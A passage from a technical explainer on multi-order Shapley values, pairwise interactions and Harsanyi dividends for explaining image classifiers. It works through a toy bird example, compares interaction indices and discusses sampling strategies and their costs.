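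The ordinary Shapley value is the average of the values at all n orders. An interaction of order k contributes to the n−1−k values above order k, so its weight in the average is (n−1−k)/n. For the eye, the Shapley value is 1 + (3/4)·1 + (2/4)·3 + (1/4)·5 = 4.5, as before.

Adding up these Shapley values over all regions gives the output for the whole image, because of efficiency:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ_i φ^(0)(i) + Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} Σ_{m=0}^{n−2} [ (n−1−m) / (n(n−1)) ] · I^(m)(i,j)

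The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts eye and beak once as (E, B) and once as (B, E). For the bird, the regions shown alone contribute 1 in total, all of it from the eye. The interactions contribute 9:

| Order m | Sum of I^(m) over ordered pairs | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3/12 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 24 | 2/12 | 4 |
| 2 | 42 | 1/12 | 3.5 |
| Total | | | 9 |

The total is 1 + 9 = 10, the output for the full image. Counting each pair once without doubling the weights would give 5.5.

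*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) treats each weighted interaction in this sum as a specific reason for the network's output. The arithmetic is exact, but that interpretation is harder to defend. The 3 units that the bird's eye and beak produce together appear in all three rows of the table, so the rows don't correspond to separate parts of the network's formula. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also proposed a purified version of the interactions, based on Harsanyi dividends.

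The weights are also partly a matter of choice. The formula starts from regions shown alone and adds interactions. We could instead start from the leave-one-out values and subtract the steps on the way down. An interaction of order m is missing from the m+1 values of orders 0 to m, so the same reasoning gives

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ_i φ^(n−1)(i) − Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} Σ_{m=0}^{n−2} [ (m+1) / (n(n−1)) ] · I^(m)(i,j)

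For the bird, this is 25 − (0.5 + 4 + 10.5) = 10. Both formulas hold for every network, but they weight the orders in opposite ways. On a 16 × 16 grid, the first gives order 0 a weight 255 times that of order 254, while the second, whose weights are negative, gives order 254 a weight 255 times that of order 0. The larger weight on low orders in the first formula therefore doesn't show that low-order interactions matter more to the network.

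### Interactions and the random-masking curve

The random-masking curve V(s) from the previous section, the average output with s regions visible, also determines the average interaction at each order. The derivation starts from the identity found there, divided by n:

V(s+1) − V(s) = (1/n) · Σ_i φ^(s)(i)

Now average the step identity over all regions i. The left-hand side becomes the average value at order m+1 minus the average value at order m, which is the difference between two successive rises in the curve. The right-hand side becomes the average interaction over all pairs. Therefore

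mean of I^(m)(i,j) over all pairs = V(m+2) − 2·V(m+1) + V(m)

The right-hand side is a second difference, which measures how sharply the curve bends. For the bird, V(0) through V(4) are 0, 0.25, 1, 3.75 and 10. The successive rises are 0.25, 0.75, 2.75 and 6.25, and the differences between them are 0.5, 2 and 3.5. Averaging the six pairs directly also gives 3/6 = 0.5 at order 0, 12/6 = 2 at order 1 and 21/6 = 3.5 at order 2.

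The signed average interaction over all pairs depends only on the shape of the curve of average output as more of the image becomes visible. It is positive if the output rises faster and faster, and negative if the curve levels off. The average output at three neighbouring levels of masking is enough to determine the average interaction of one order, so none of the 32,640 pairs in a 16 × 16 grid needs to be measured individually.

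Ren and colleagues derived a related formula when they studied dropout, which here means hiding a random part of the image. In the notation used here, the average output with k visible regions is

V(k) = v(∅) + (k/n) · Σ_i φ^(0)(i) + Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} Σ_{m=0}^{k−2} [ (k−1−m) / (n(n−1)) ] · I^(m)(i,j)

With three of the bird's regions visible, this gives 0.75 + 1 + 2 = 3.75. Interactions above order k−2 don't appear because they need more than k visible regions. Ren and colleagues conclude that dropout removes high-order interactions and affects low-order ones only slightly. This is true relative to the weight each order had before. Hiding one of the four regions changes the weights on orders 0, 1 and 2 from 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12 to 2/12, 1/12 and 0. Every order loses 1/12, which removes the highest order entirely. Each order's contribution to the fall in output therefore depends on the size of its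 interactions as well as on the proportion of its weight that it loses.

Deng and colleagues used two points on the curve to build a signal for training networks on chosen orders. They took the average output with r₂n visible regions and subtracted r₂/r₁ times the average output with r₁n visible regions, where r₁ and r₂ are fractions of the image and r₁ is smaller. This scaling cancels the effects of regions shown alone. Interactions shared by the two sets keep a positive weight under their theorem, although their 2025 paper offers the intuition that the subtraction cancels all of them. For the bird with two and four visible regions, the signal is V(4) − 2·V(2) = 8. The weights on orders 0, 1 and 2 are 1/12, 2/12 and 1/12, so the contributions are 0.5, 4 and 3.5. Order 0 still contributes, but with a smaller weight than in the full output.

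The curve does not show interactions that cancel across pairs. For the network with the output E + 3·E·B − 3·E·W, the curve is a straight line from 0 to 1, and the average interaction is zero at every order. But at every order, the interaction between eye and beak is 3, and the one between eye and wing is −3. The average absolute interaction over the six pairs is 1. To detect such interactions, a researcher has to measure each pair separately and average the absolute values of the interactions, as Deng and colleagues did in both papers.

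## Does a high order contain only high-order interactions?

No, a high-order value includes the joint effects of large sets of regions, but also those of small sets, down to pairs and single regions. The bird's eye has values of 1, 2, 5 and 10 at orders 0 to 3. The largest increase, 5, comes when the context grows from two regions to three, even though the formula v = E + 3·E·B + 6·E·B·W has no term that needs all four regions. To find the source of this increase, we have to split the output into parts that each belong to one exact set of regions.

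### The part of the output that belongs to one set

The *Harsanyi dividend* of a set T, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, is the output for T minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets:

d(T) = v(T) − Σ_{L ⊊ T} d(L), with d(∅) = v(∅)

With only the eye visible, the bird network outputs 1, so d({E}) = 1. Eye and beak together give 4, of which the eye alone accounts for 1, so their dividend is 3. Eye, beak and wing give 10, and subtracting 1 and 3 leaves 6. All the other dividends are zero. We can also calculate a dividend directly from the outputs, with alternating signs:

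d(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T|−|L|} · v(L)

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) calls this formula by its mathematical name, the Möbius transform. Every output v(S) is the sum of the dividends d(T) over all sets T contained in S.

A dividend behaves like a logical AND, because it contributes to the output only when every region in its set is visible. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, therefore treat sets with large dividends as patterns that the network has memorised, such as a bird's head made of forehead, eyes and beak. They point out that the dividends reproduce the output for all 2^n masked versions of an image. This is true of any function, so it isn't evidence about networks. They also claim, from experiments, that most dividends are close to zero and that fewer than 100 are usually enough to approximate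 all those outputs.

Even a short list of dividends may not match how a network computes its output. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least two of eye, beak and wing are visible, and 0 otherwise. Each of the three pairs has a dividend of 1. With all three regions visible, the pairs' dividends add up to 3, but the output is only 1, so the triple has a dividend of −2. This negative number appears because we are describing a counting rule as a sum of ANDs. The network has no mechanism that recognises the complete bird and subtracts 2.

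### What each order adds up

When region i joins a context S, it completes every set made of i and some of the regions in S. Its marginal contribution is therefore a sum of dividends:

v(S∪{i}) − v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} d(T∪{i})

The value of order m averages this over all contexts of m regions. A given set T enters the average only when all its regions happen to be in the context. For a random context of size m, the probability of that is C(m,|T|)/C(n−1,|T|), which gives

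φ^(m)(i) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i}} [ C(m,|T|) / C(n−1,|T|) ] · d(T∪{i})

C(m,|T|) is zero when T has more than m regions, so order m leaves out all joint effects of more than m+1 regions. But it doesn't leave out any smaller ones. The weight of each set rises with m until it reaches 1 at the highest order, where every dividend that involves region i counts in full. For the bird's eye, the parts are:

| Order m | Eye alone | Eye and beak | Eye, beak and wing | Value |
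|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The pair contributes 1 and the triple contributes 4 to the last step of 5. The step is large because the third context region guarantees that both the beak and the wing are visible.

Averaging the weights over all orders gives 1/(|T|+1), so the ordinary Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the regions of its set, as it did with the three terms of the bird formula. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compares this division with leave-one-out on a network that recognises a study room. The network's output is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each word is 1 if the object is visible. The Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3, while leave-one-out gives it all 5. From the lowest order to the highest,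 the book's values are 3, 3 and 5, and their mean is 3 + 2/3.

#### What a change at high orders can show

Because small sets gain weight as the context grows, a small change in many pairs can look like a high-order effect. On a 16 × 16 grid, if editing an image lowers the dividend of every pair containing region i by 0.001 and changes nothing else, the value of order 1 falls by 0.001 but that of order 255 falls by 0.255. A plot of the change against the order would show almost no change at low orders and a large drop at high orders, even though only the dividends of pairs changed.

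If a region's values at orders 0 to m stay exactly the same, so do the average dividends of the sets of up to m+1 regions that contain it. Any change at higher orders must then come from larger sets. To attribute a change to large joint effects, a researcher therefore has to show how the curve changes at both low and high orders.

### Two meanings of "order"

The order of a multi-order Shapley value is the number of other regions that are visible, whereas much of the work on interactions uses "order" for the number of regions that act jointly. Ren, Zhou and colleagues use the second meaning, so a pattern "of the k-th order" is an AND among k regions. The effect of eye and beak is of order 2 in their terms, but it contributes to the eye's value at context orders 1, 2 and 3.

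Pairwise interactions have the same ambiguity. Ren and colleagues describe high-order interactions as complex collaborations among many pixels. But an interaction of order m is defined as the interaction between two regions when m others are visible, and those others may not affect it. If a network's output were 3·E·B, the interaction between eye and beak would be 3 at every order, including the highest, even though it involves no other regions.

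Deng, Zou and colleagues use "order" in another sense. They approximate the network by a Taylor expansion, a sum of products of powers of the inputs, and define a term's order as the sum of its exponents. A term that multiplies the square of the eye input by the nose and mouth inputs therefore has order 4, although it involves three regions.

### Recovering the effects of one size

Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem in their 2020 note, where they call I^(m) a "mixture" of interactions of different orders. Their purified version separates them. For a pair i and j, the *pure interaction component* P^(m)(i,j) is the average dividend of the sets made of i, j and exactly m other regions. The same reasoning as for single regions gives

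I^(m)(i,j) = Σ_{p=0}^{m} C(m,p) · P^(p)(i,j)

For eye and beak, P^(0) is the pair's own dividend, 3. At p = 1, the third region is either the wing, with a dividend of 6, or the grass, with a dividend of 0, so P^(1) is their average, 3. P^(2) is 0 because nothing needs all four regions. The formula gives interactions of 3, 3 + 3 = 6 and 3 + 2·3 + 0 = 9 at orders 0, 1 and 2, the same values as before. P^(0) has a coefficient of 1 at every order, so each I^(m) contains the pair's own dividend in full.

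The binomial coefficient in the note is upside down, with p above m. As written, it is zero whenever p is smaller than m, so no smaller effect would enter I^(m). This would contradict the note's description of a mixture.

To purify the measured interactions I, we work upwards from order 0 and subtract what the smaller components contribute. The pure components are P^(0) = I^(0), P^(1) = I^(1) − P^(0) and P^(2) = I^(2) − P^(0) − 2·P^(1). For eye and wing, the measured interactions of 0, 3 and 6 at orders 0, 1 and 2 give pure components of 0, 3 and 0. The measured interaction therefore rises with order only because of the triple of eye, beak and wing.

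#### The same calculation for a single region

A region's values can be purified with nothing more than repeated subtraction. Let A_k be the average dividend of the sets made of region i and exactly k others. Since there are C(n−1,k) such sets, the formula for φ^(m)(i) simplifies to

φ^(m)(i) = Σ_{k=0}^{m} C(m,k) · A_k

This is Newton's formula for a sequence in terms of its *forward differences*, the differences between neighbouring values, then the differences between those differences, and so on. The k-th difference at m = 0 is therefore A_k. For the eye:

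| Order m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| First difference | 1 | 3 | 5 | |
| Second difference | 2 | 2 | | |
| Third difference | 0 | | | |

The column under order 0 contains the pure effects: 1 for the eye alone, and average dividends of 1 for pairs, 2 for triples and 0 for the full set of four. The eye belongs to three pairs and three triples, so the totals are 3 and 6, which are the coefficients in the formula. The first differences in the second row are the changes from each order to the next. Only the first of these, 1, is free of larger joint effects.

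The random-masking curve gives the same information for the image as a whole. Its values are 0, 0.25, 1, 3.75 and 10, and its first, second, third and fourth differences, starting from the left end, are 0.25, 0.5, 1.5 and 0. These are the average dividends of sets with one, two, three and four regions. There are 4, 6, 4 and 1 such sets, so the total dividends are 1, 3, 6 and 0.

On a real grid, repeated differences magnify sampling errors, which limits the method to small sets. The pure effects of large sets are therefore much harder to measure than the values of high orders.

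### What averaging hides

Purification separates sets by size but still averages over all sets of the same size, so interactions with opposite signs can still cancel. In the earlier example, the beak and the wing change the eye's contribution by equal and opposite amounts. The eye's pairs have dividends of 3, −3 and 0, which average to zero. If the eye also has no effect of its own, so that v = 3·E·B − 3·E·W, its values and pure effects are all zero, like those of the grass, which never affects the output. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, make the same point about ordinary Shapley values, which can be zero for a feature that takes part in several interactions with different signs.

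Measuring each pair separately reveals this cancellation. But each pairwise interaction is itself an average over contexts, so values from different contexts can also cancel. If the output is 6·E·B·W − 6·E·B·G, the interaction between eye and beak is 6 when only the wing is visible with them and −6 when only the grass is. These values cancel, so the average interaction is zero at every order.

Ren and colleagues introduced a ratio that detects this second kind of cancellation. For each pair, it divides the size of the average interaction by the average size of the interaction:

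D^(m) = mean over images and pairs of [ |mean of Δv(i,j,S)| / mean of |Δv(i,j,S)| ]

Both means inside the bracket run over all contexts S of m regions. The ratio is 1 if a pair's interaction has the same sign in every context, and 0 if positive and negative interactions cancel completely. At order 1, the ratio for eye and beak is 1 in the original bird network, where the interactions are 9 and 3, and 0 in the network with 6·E·B·W − 6·E·B·G.

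Ren and colleagues call D^(m) "disentanglement" and use it to compare standard networks with adversarially trained ones. On their reading, a high value means that interactions of order m represent one specific category, and a low value means that they represent a mix. But the ratio is calculated from the output for only one class. A pair of regions could raise the outputs for both "bird" and "aeroplane" in every context and have a ratio of 1 for each. The ratio can also be low when all the evidence concerns a single class. In the network that needs any two of eye, beak and wing, eye and beak have an interaction of 1 when the grass is visible, because together they reach the threshold. When the wing is visible, their interaction is −1, because either one is enough. The ratio is 0, although all three parts are evidence for a bird. "Consistency ratio" is a better name, since the formula measures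 only whether the sign stays the same.

At orders 0 and n−2, each pair has only one context, so any pair that interacts there has a ratio of 1 in any network. If researchers draw K random contexts for a pair whose interactions are normally distributed around zero, the expected ratio is about 1/√K rather than 0. A plot of D^(m) that is low at middle orders and high at the ends could therefore result from the number of contexts as well as from the network. The final mean also gives each pair the same weight, however weak its interaction, and the ratio is undefined for pairs that don't interact at all.

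### Other ways of scoring joint effects

With few players, we can calculate every dividend. Bordt and von Luxburg did this for classifiers with at most ten features, which requires no more than 1,024 outputs per prediction. They averaged the sizes of the sets, weighted by the absolute values of their dividends. For the bird network, this average is (1·1 + 2·3 + 3·6)/10 = 2.5 regions. In their experiments, classifiers that label an example by its most similar training examples had a very high average but tended to be less accurate than models without interactions.

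A 16 × 16 grid has 2^256 dividends, too many to calculate or read. One alternative is to score only sets up to a chosen size k and spread the effects of larger sets among them. Muschalik and colleagues list several indices of this kind. With k = 1, they all reduce to the Shapley value, and with k = n, they all equal the dividends. For values of k in between, the indices differ. Tsai and colleagues show that the usual axioms (linearity, symmetry, efficiency and a score of zero for irrelevant players) allow many indices once sets of two or more players have scores, so each index needs an additional principle.

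The *Shapley–Taylor index* gives every set smaller than k exactly its dividend and divides the dividend of each larger set equally among its subsets of size k. *Faith-Shap* chooses the scores whose sums best fit v(S) over all sets S. It minimizes the squared error, weighting each set by 1/C(n−2,|S|−1), and requires an exact match for the fully hidden and the complete image. In Bordt and von Luxburg's *n-Shapley values*, n is the maximum set size, not the number of regions. These values give sets of that size their Shapley interaction index and correct the scores of smaller sets so that all the scores add up to the correct total.

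For the bird with a maximum size of two, the three indices have to place the 6 units of eye, beak and wing somewhere among the pairs and single regions:

| Index | Eye | Beak | Wing | Eye and beak | Eye and wing | Beak and wing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| n-Shapley | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

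The Shapley interaction index on its own gives the same pair scores as the last row but keeps the ordinary Shapley values of 4.5, 3.5 and 2 for single regions. Its scores therefore add up to 22 instead of 10, which is why Tsai and colleagues criticise it for lacking efficiency.

They also object that Shapley–Taylor puts too much into the largest permitted sets. In the example, it assigns all 6 units to pairs, so the scores sum to 6 when the eye and beak are visible, although the output is 4. The Faith-Shap scores sum to 5. Faith-Shap is off by 1 whenever one or two of the three parts are visible, while Shapley–Taylor is exact for one part and off by 2 for two. With the weights above, the total squared error of Shapley–Taylor is twice as large. But Faith-Shap fits better by giving the beak a score of −1, and the beak never lowers the output, so it would be misleading to read that score as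 the beak's own effect.

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree here only because the largest joint effect involves three regions. If the formula also contained 12·E·B·W·G, n-Shapley values would add 4 to each pair and subtract 3 from each region. Faith-Shap would add 3.6 and subtract 2.4, and Shapley–Taylor would add 2 to each pair and leave the single regions unchanged. If we raise the maximum size to three for the original bird, all three indices return the exact dividends, 1, 3 and 6. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this happens whenever no joint effect involves more regions than the maximum size.

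#### The same pair scores in terms of context size

The three pair scores are also weighted averages of the multi-order interactions I^(m). For four regions, the weights on orders 0, 1 and 2 are:

| Index | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Eye and beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6 |
| n-Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 |

In general, the Shapley–Taylor weight of I^(m) is 2·(n−1−m)/(n(n−1)). Ren and colleagues use the same weight for each pair when they decompose the network's output into effects of single regions and interactions of different orders. Their decomposition is therefore the Shapley–Taylor index with a maximum size of two, split by context size. Its single-region terms contain only the effects of single regions, but each pair term can also contain joint effects of three or more regions.

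### Do negative interactions make Shapley values too low?

*Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) argues that the Shapley value can give important regions too little credit. A player's Shapley value includes a weighted sum of its interactions with the others, so negative interactions lower it. A *convex* game, where players add at least as much to larger groups as to smaller ones, has no negative interactions. Neural networks are usually not convex, because they include operations such as taking a maximum, which makes similar inputs redundant.

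In one of their examples, eight players form two groups. The first group's output is the largest number among its visible members, which have 1, 1, 1 and 4. The second group works in the same way with 6, 6, 6 and 7, and the two outputs are added. One might expect player 8, who has the 7, to get more credit than player 4, who has the 4. But the Shapley values are 2.5 for player 8 and 3.25 for player 4. The values of each order show where this reversal comes from:

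| Order m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | 4 | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 3.03 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Player 8 | 7 | 4.43 | 2.71 | 1.69 | 1.17 | 1 | 2.5 |

Player 8 is ahead when few other players are visible but falls behind from order 2 onward, when one of the players with a 6 is likely to be visible already.

Saturation can have the same effect. In another of their examples, two inputs feed a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, and either input alone brings it close to 1. The stronger input has a Shapley value of 2.51, while a weaker input to a second sigmoid, which receives almost nothing from other inputs, has a value of 3.73.

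Chang and colleagues' *Aggregated Positive Interactions* method replaces every negative interaction with zero before adding up the interactions. Player 8 then scores 7 and player 4 scores 4. The scores equal the Shapley values in convex games, but in other games they no longer add up to the output. In the example with eight players, they total 32, while the output is 11. Chang and colleagues accept this because they see efficiency as the cause of the problem.

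Whether 2.5 is too low for player 8 depends on what the score is for. If the goal is to find which player can achieve most alone, 7 is the better score. If it is to measure what the full group would lose by removing a player, 1 is better, since another player would still supply 6. The Shapley value averages over these two situations and those in between. The multi-order values show player 8's potential through its order-0 value of 7, while keeping the evidence that it is largely redundant.

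Removing negative interactions also treats evidence for a class differently from evidence against it. Suppose the only regions are the two patches of a bicycle wheel, which each lower the output for "bird" by 4 alone and lower it by 5 together. Their interaction is +3, so the method keeps it and each patch scores −4 + 3/2 = −2.5. If we reverse the sign of the output, the patches raise it by 4 alone and by 5 together. The interaction is now −3, so the method removes it and each patch scores 4 instead of 2.5. The patches are equally redundant in both cases, but the redundancy reduces the size of their scores only in the first. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding negative interactions can misrepresent a model when decreases in the output are meaningful, as in regression. A decrease in an image classifier's output can be just as meaningful when a region counts against the class.

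## How are the orders estimated, and at what cost?

Calculating every order exactly requires running the network once for each of the 2^n possible sets of visible regions. A 4 × 4 grid requires 65,536 masked images, which a computer that processes 1,000 images per second can finish in about a minute. Muschalik and colleagues calculated and stored all the outputs for their test games with up to 16 players. A 16 × 16 grid has about 10^77 possible sets, so researchers average over a random sample of contexts instead.

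Even with sampling, analyzing single pixels takes too much computation. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and revealing them one by one takes more than 50,000 runs of the network for just one contribution per pixel. With a 16 × 16 grid, the same procedure takes 257 runs.

A coarser grid reduces the computation further, but it changes what the orders measure. If the bird's eye and beak fell into a single head cell H, the formula v = E + 3·E·B + 6·E·B·W would become 4·H + 6·H·W. The interaction between eye and beak would then count as part of the head's own effect at order 0, and no measurement on this grid could recover it. Curves from different grids are also hard to compare when the orders are fractions of n, because half the cells of a 4 × 4 grid show the object in much larger pieces than half the cells of a 16 × 16 grid.

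### What the published studies sampled

Ren and colleagues randomly sampled 200 of the 32,640 pairs of regions in a 16 × 16 grid, and 100 contexts for each pair at each order. Computing the interaction for one pair in one context takes four network evaluations, so each order takes 80,000 per image. The 11 orders they tabulate take 880,000, or about 15 minutes at 1,000 evaluations per second.

Deng and colleagues measured interactions in image classifiers, language models, point-cloud networks and networks for tabular data. In the earlier conference version, they used 50 correctly classified images per dataset, 200 pairs per image, 100 contexts per pair and 13 orders. The lowest and highest orders have only one context per pair, so the total is about 44 million evaluations for each network, or 12 hours at the same speed. They only paired patches that lay within two patches of each other, because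 networks usually encode stronger interactions between neighbours. On a 16 × 16 grid, this leaves each patch at most 24 of its 255 possible partners, so the averages describe only nearby pairs.

They also sampled 100 contexts per pair on tabular data, where exact calculation would have taken fewer evaluations. For one dataset with 12 input variables, and therefore 66 pairs, sampling takes up to 26,400 evaluations for a single order, while computing every interaction of every order exactly takes 4,096.

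### Sampling by arrival order

Single-region values take less work than pairs, because one random arrival order gives a contribution at every order:

1. Put the n regions in random order.
2. Run the network on the fully hidden image, then reveal the regions one at a time and run it again after each.
3. Subtract each output from the next one. The region that arrived when m others were visible now has one sampled contribution of order m.
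4. Add each contribution to the running average for that region and order, and start again with a new random order.

In the earlier example, where the regions arrive in the order grass, beak, eye, wing, the increments 0, 0, 4 and 6 are samples of orders 0, 1, 2 and 3, each for a different region. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) describes the same procedure for ordinary Shapley values, with one running average per player. Multi-order values only require a separate average for each player at each position.

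One arrival order costs n+1 evaluations and fills n of the n² combinations of region and order. Filling each combination K times therefore takes about K·n·(n+1) evaluations:

| Grid | Regions n | Exact calculation | Sampling with K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 27,200 |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | about 10^59 | 3.9 million |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | about 10^77 | 6.6 million |

For 16 regions, sampling saves little more than half the work, so exact calculation is usually better. Measuring every combination separately would require almost twice as many outputs as using arrival orders, because each contribution would need two outputs of its own, whereas most outputs in an arrival order are used for two contributions.

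With purely random orders, some combinations get more samples than others. We can even out the samples by repeatedly moving the first region in each order to the end until every region has held every position once.

The rotations can reduce the number of evaluations further. If the regions are placed at random around a circle, running the network on every unbroken arc takes n(n−1) + 2 evaluations, including those for the empty and full images. Removing the region at either end of an arc leaves another arc, so each arc gives a contribution for both end regions. With eye, beak, wing and grass around the circle, the eye's estimates at orders 0 to 3 are 1, 2.5, 5.5 and 10, compared with true values of 1, 2, 5 and 10. For 16 regions, 50 circles give 100 contributions per combination from 12,002 evaluations, although the two contributions from one circle aren't independent.

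### How many contexts are enough?

If a region's contributions at one order have a standard deviation of σ, the average of K independent samples has a standard error of σ/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many contexts. The variance falls in proportion to 1/K, not 1/√K as *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) states.

Maleki and colleagues derive sample sizes that keep the error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. One uses the variance σ² of the contributions and the other their range r, the largest contribution minus the smallest:

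K ≥ σ² / (δ·ε²) or K ≥ r²·ln(2/δ) / (2·ε²)

At order 2, the bird's eye adds 10, 4 or 1, so the variance is 14 and the range is 9. For a region with that much variation on a large grid, keeping the error below 0.5 with 95% probability requires 1,120 contexts by the first formula and 598 by the second. The usual normal approximation gives about 215. Castro, Gómez and Tejada had used that approximation for Shapley values in 2009, but Maleki and colleagues object that it is exact only for infinitely many samples and leaves an unknown error for any finite number. Their own formulas need a variance or range, which researchers rarely know in advance. If the output is a probability, every contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r is at most 2, but there is no such limit if the output is a log-probability.

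The same samples give a much more precise estimate of the ordinary Shapley value than of any single order. With 16 regions and K = 100, each order's value is an average of 100 contributions, and the Shapley value is an average of all 1,600. If the contributions vary equally at all orders, the standard error of a single order is about four times that of the Shapley value.

### Sampling each context size separately

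*Stratified sampling* divides a population into groups, or strata, and samples each group separately. Maleki and colleagues proposed it for estimating Shapley values, which they write as an average over context sizes. Each order is then a stratum, and the average within it is the multi-order value for that order.

For the bird's eye, the contributions have a variance of 16.25 when we weight the contexts as in the Shapley value. Differences between the averages of the four orders account for 12.25 of this, and differences within orders for 4. If we draw the same number of contexts from each order, the differences between orders no longer add to the sampling error, so the variance of the estimated Shapley value falls to about a quarter of its previous size.

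*Neyman allocation*, which draws contexts in proportion to each order's standard deviation, is more efficient than drawing equal numbers from every order. The variances within the eye's orders 0 to 3 are 0, 2, 14 and 0, so order 2 gets about 2.6 times as many contexts as order 1, and the variance of the estimated Shapley value again falls by more than half. Estimating orders 1 and 2 with equal precision instead requires drawing in proportion to the variance, which means seven times as many contexts at order 2.

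In 2017, Castro and colleagues combined strata based on arrival position with Neyman allocation, according to *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (Wei and Wei, 2025). Castro's group tested the method on voting, cost-sharing and similar games, not on neural networks. When the variances within the strata are unknown, adaptive methods estimate them during sampling and adjust the allocation. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* builds on this approach for database queries.

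Wei and Wei avoid sampling for a game with a known formula, in which devices work or fail independently. With 100 devices, their method takes about 18,000 arithmetic operations and has an error below 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, while sampling 100,000 arrival orders takes 40 million operations and has an error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁴. A trained image classifier has no such simple formula, so their method can't be used on it.

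### Using every output for every region

Kolpaczki and colleagues dispense with individual contributions in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023). Their method, *Stratified SVARM*, relies on the fact that the value of order m is a difference between two averages:

φ^(m)(i) = mean of v(S∪{i}) − mean of v(S), over contexts S of m regions without i

The two averages can come from different contexts, so one run of the network improves the estimates for all n regions. The output for a set of s regions updates the first average at order s−1 for every region in the set and the second average at order s for every region outside it.

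Kolpaczki and colleagues show that, with T evaluations, the mean squared error of an estimated Shapley value is at most of the order of log n / (T − n·log n) if the variance within each stratum stays below a fixed limit. The subtracted n·log n evaluations give every average its first sample. Sampling arrival orders gives each region only one contribution per n+1 evaluations, so the corresponding error is proportional to n/T. Kolpaczki and colleagues add that the main benefit of stratifying, lower variance within strata, doesn't appear in this kind of bound.

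Arrival orders can still be more accurate, because the variances in the two formulas are different. The grass in the bird image adds 0 in every context, so a single arrival order gives its exact contribution. Stratified SVARM compares the average output of some sets with grass to the average output of other sets without it. These sets also differ in whether they include the eye, beak and wing, so the estimate is only close to 0. Arrival orders work best when a region adds about the same amount in different contexts, and Stratified SVARM when sets of the same size have similar outputs.

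*SVARM-IQ* extends the idea to interactions. For each pair of regions, it averages the model's outputs separately over sets that contain both regions, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each output contributes to one of these four averages for every pair.

Both methods are part of shapiq, the software package that Muschalik and colleagues describe. They compared the package's seven algorithms for Shapley values and seven for interactions on 100 test games. The two SVARM methods were the most accurate in games where a group's size strongly affects its result, as when the players are training data. Methods related to *KernelSHAP* did better at explaining individual predictions. These estimate Shapley values by fitting a simple additive model to the outputs of many masked inputs, without calculating the separate orders. Muschalik and colleagues don't list multi-order values among the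 package's indices, so a researcher would have to extract the averages for each group size from a stratified method.

### Why interactions are noisier than values

The difference between the values at two neighbouring orders is an average interaction, but subtracting two estimates also combines their errors. If each value has an independent error with variance σ², the difference has an error variance of 2σ². A second difference, a − 2b + c, has an error variance of (1 + 4 + 1)σ² = 6σ², a third difference has 20σ², and the k-th difference has C(2k, k)·σ². At k = 10, the standard error is 430 times that of a single value, so repeated differences can't recover the pure effects of large sets.

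The difference between adjacent orders also gets smaller. In the earlier example of two redundant eyes on a 16 × 16 grid, each eye adds 1 if the other is hidden and 0 if it is visible, so its average contribution falls by only 1/255 per order. Near the middle orders, individual contributions have a standard deviation of about 0.5. To measure a drop of 1/255 with a standard error half that size, we would need about 130,000 independent contexts at each of the two orders.

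Reusing contexts takes far less computation. For each sampled context S, we choose a random extra region j and measure how much the eye adds with and without j. Subtracting one measurement from the other cancels whatever they share, leaving −1 if j is the other eye and 0 otherwise. About 1,000 contexts, with four outputs each, now give the same precision as before.

Arrival orders can supply these matched measurements. If region j arrives immediately after region i, with the regions in S already present, only the output for S with j alone is missing from the four needed. In the circular arrangement, all four sets are arcs, so the interaction between the two ends of an arc needs no further evaluations. Comparisons between an image and its adversarial version benefit in the same way if both use the same pairs and contexts.

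#### Noise in absolute values

Positive and negative sampling errors cancel in a signed average, but not in an average of absolute values. Suppose the true average interaction is zero for every pair, and interactions in individual contexts are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With 100 contexts per pair, the average absolute estimate is about 0.08σ instead of 0, and adding more pairs or images doesn't correct this.

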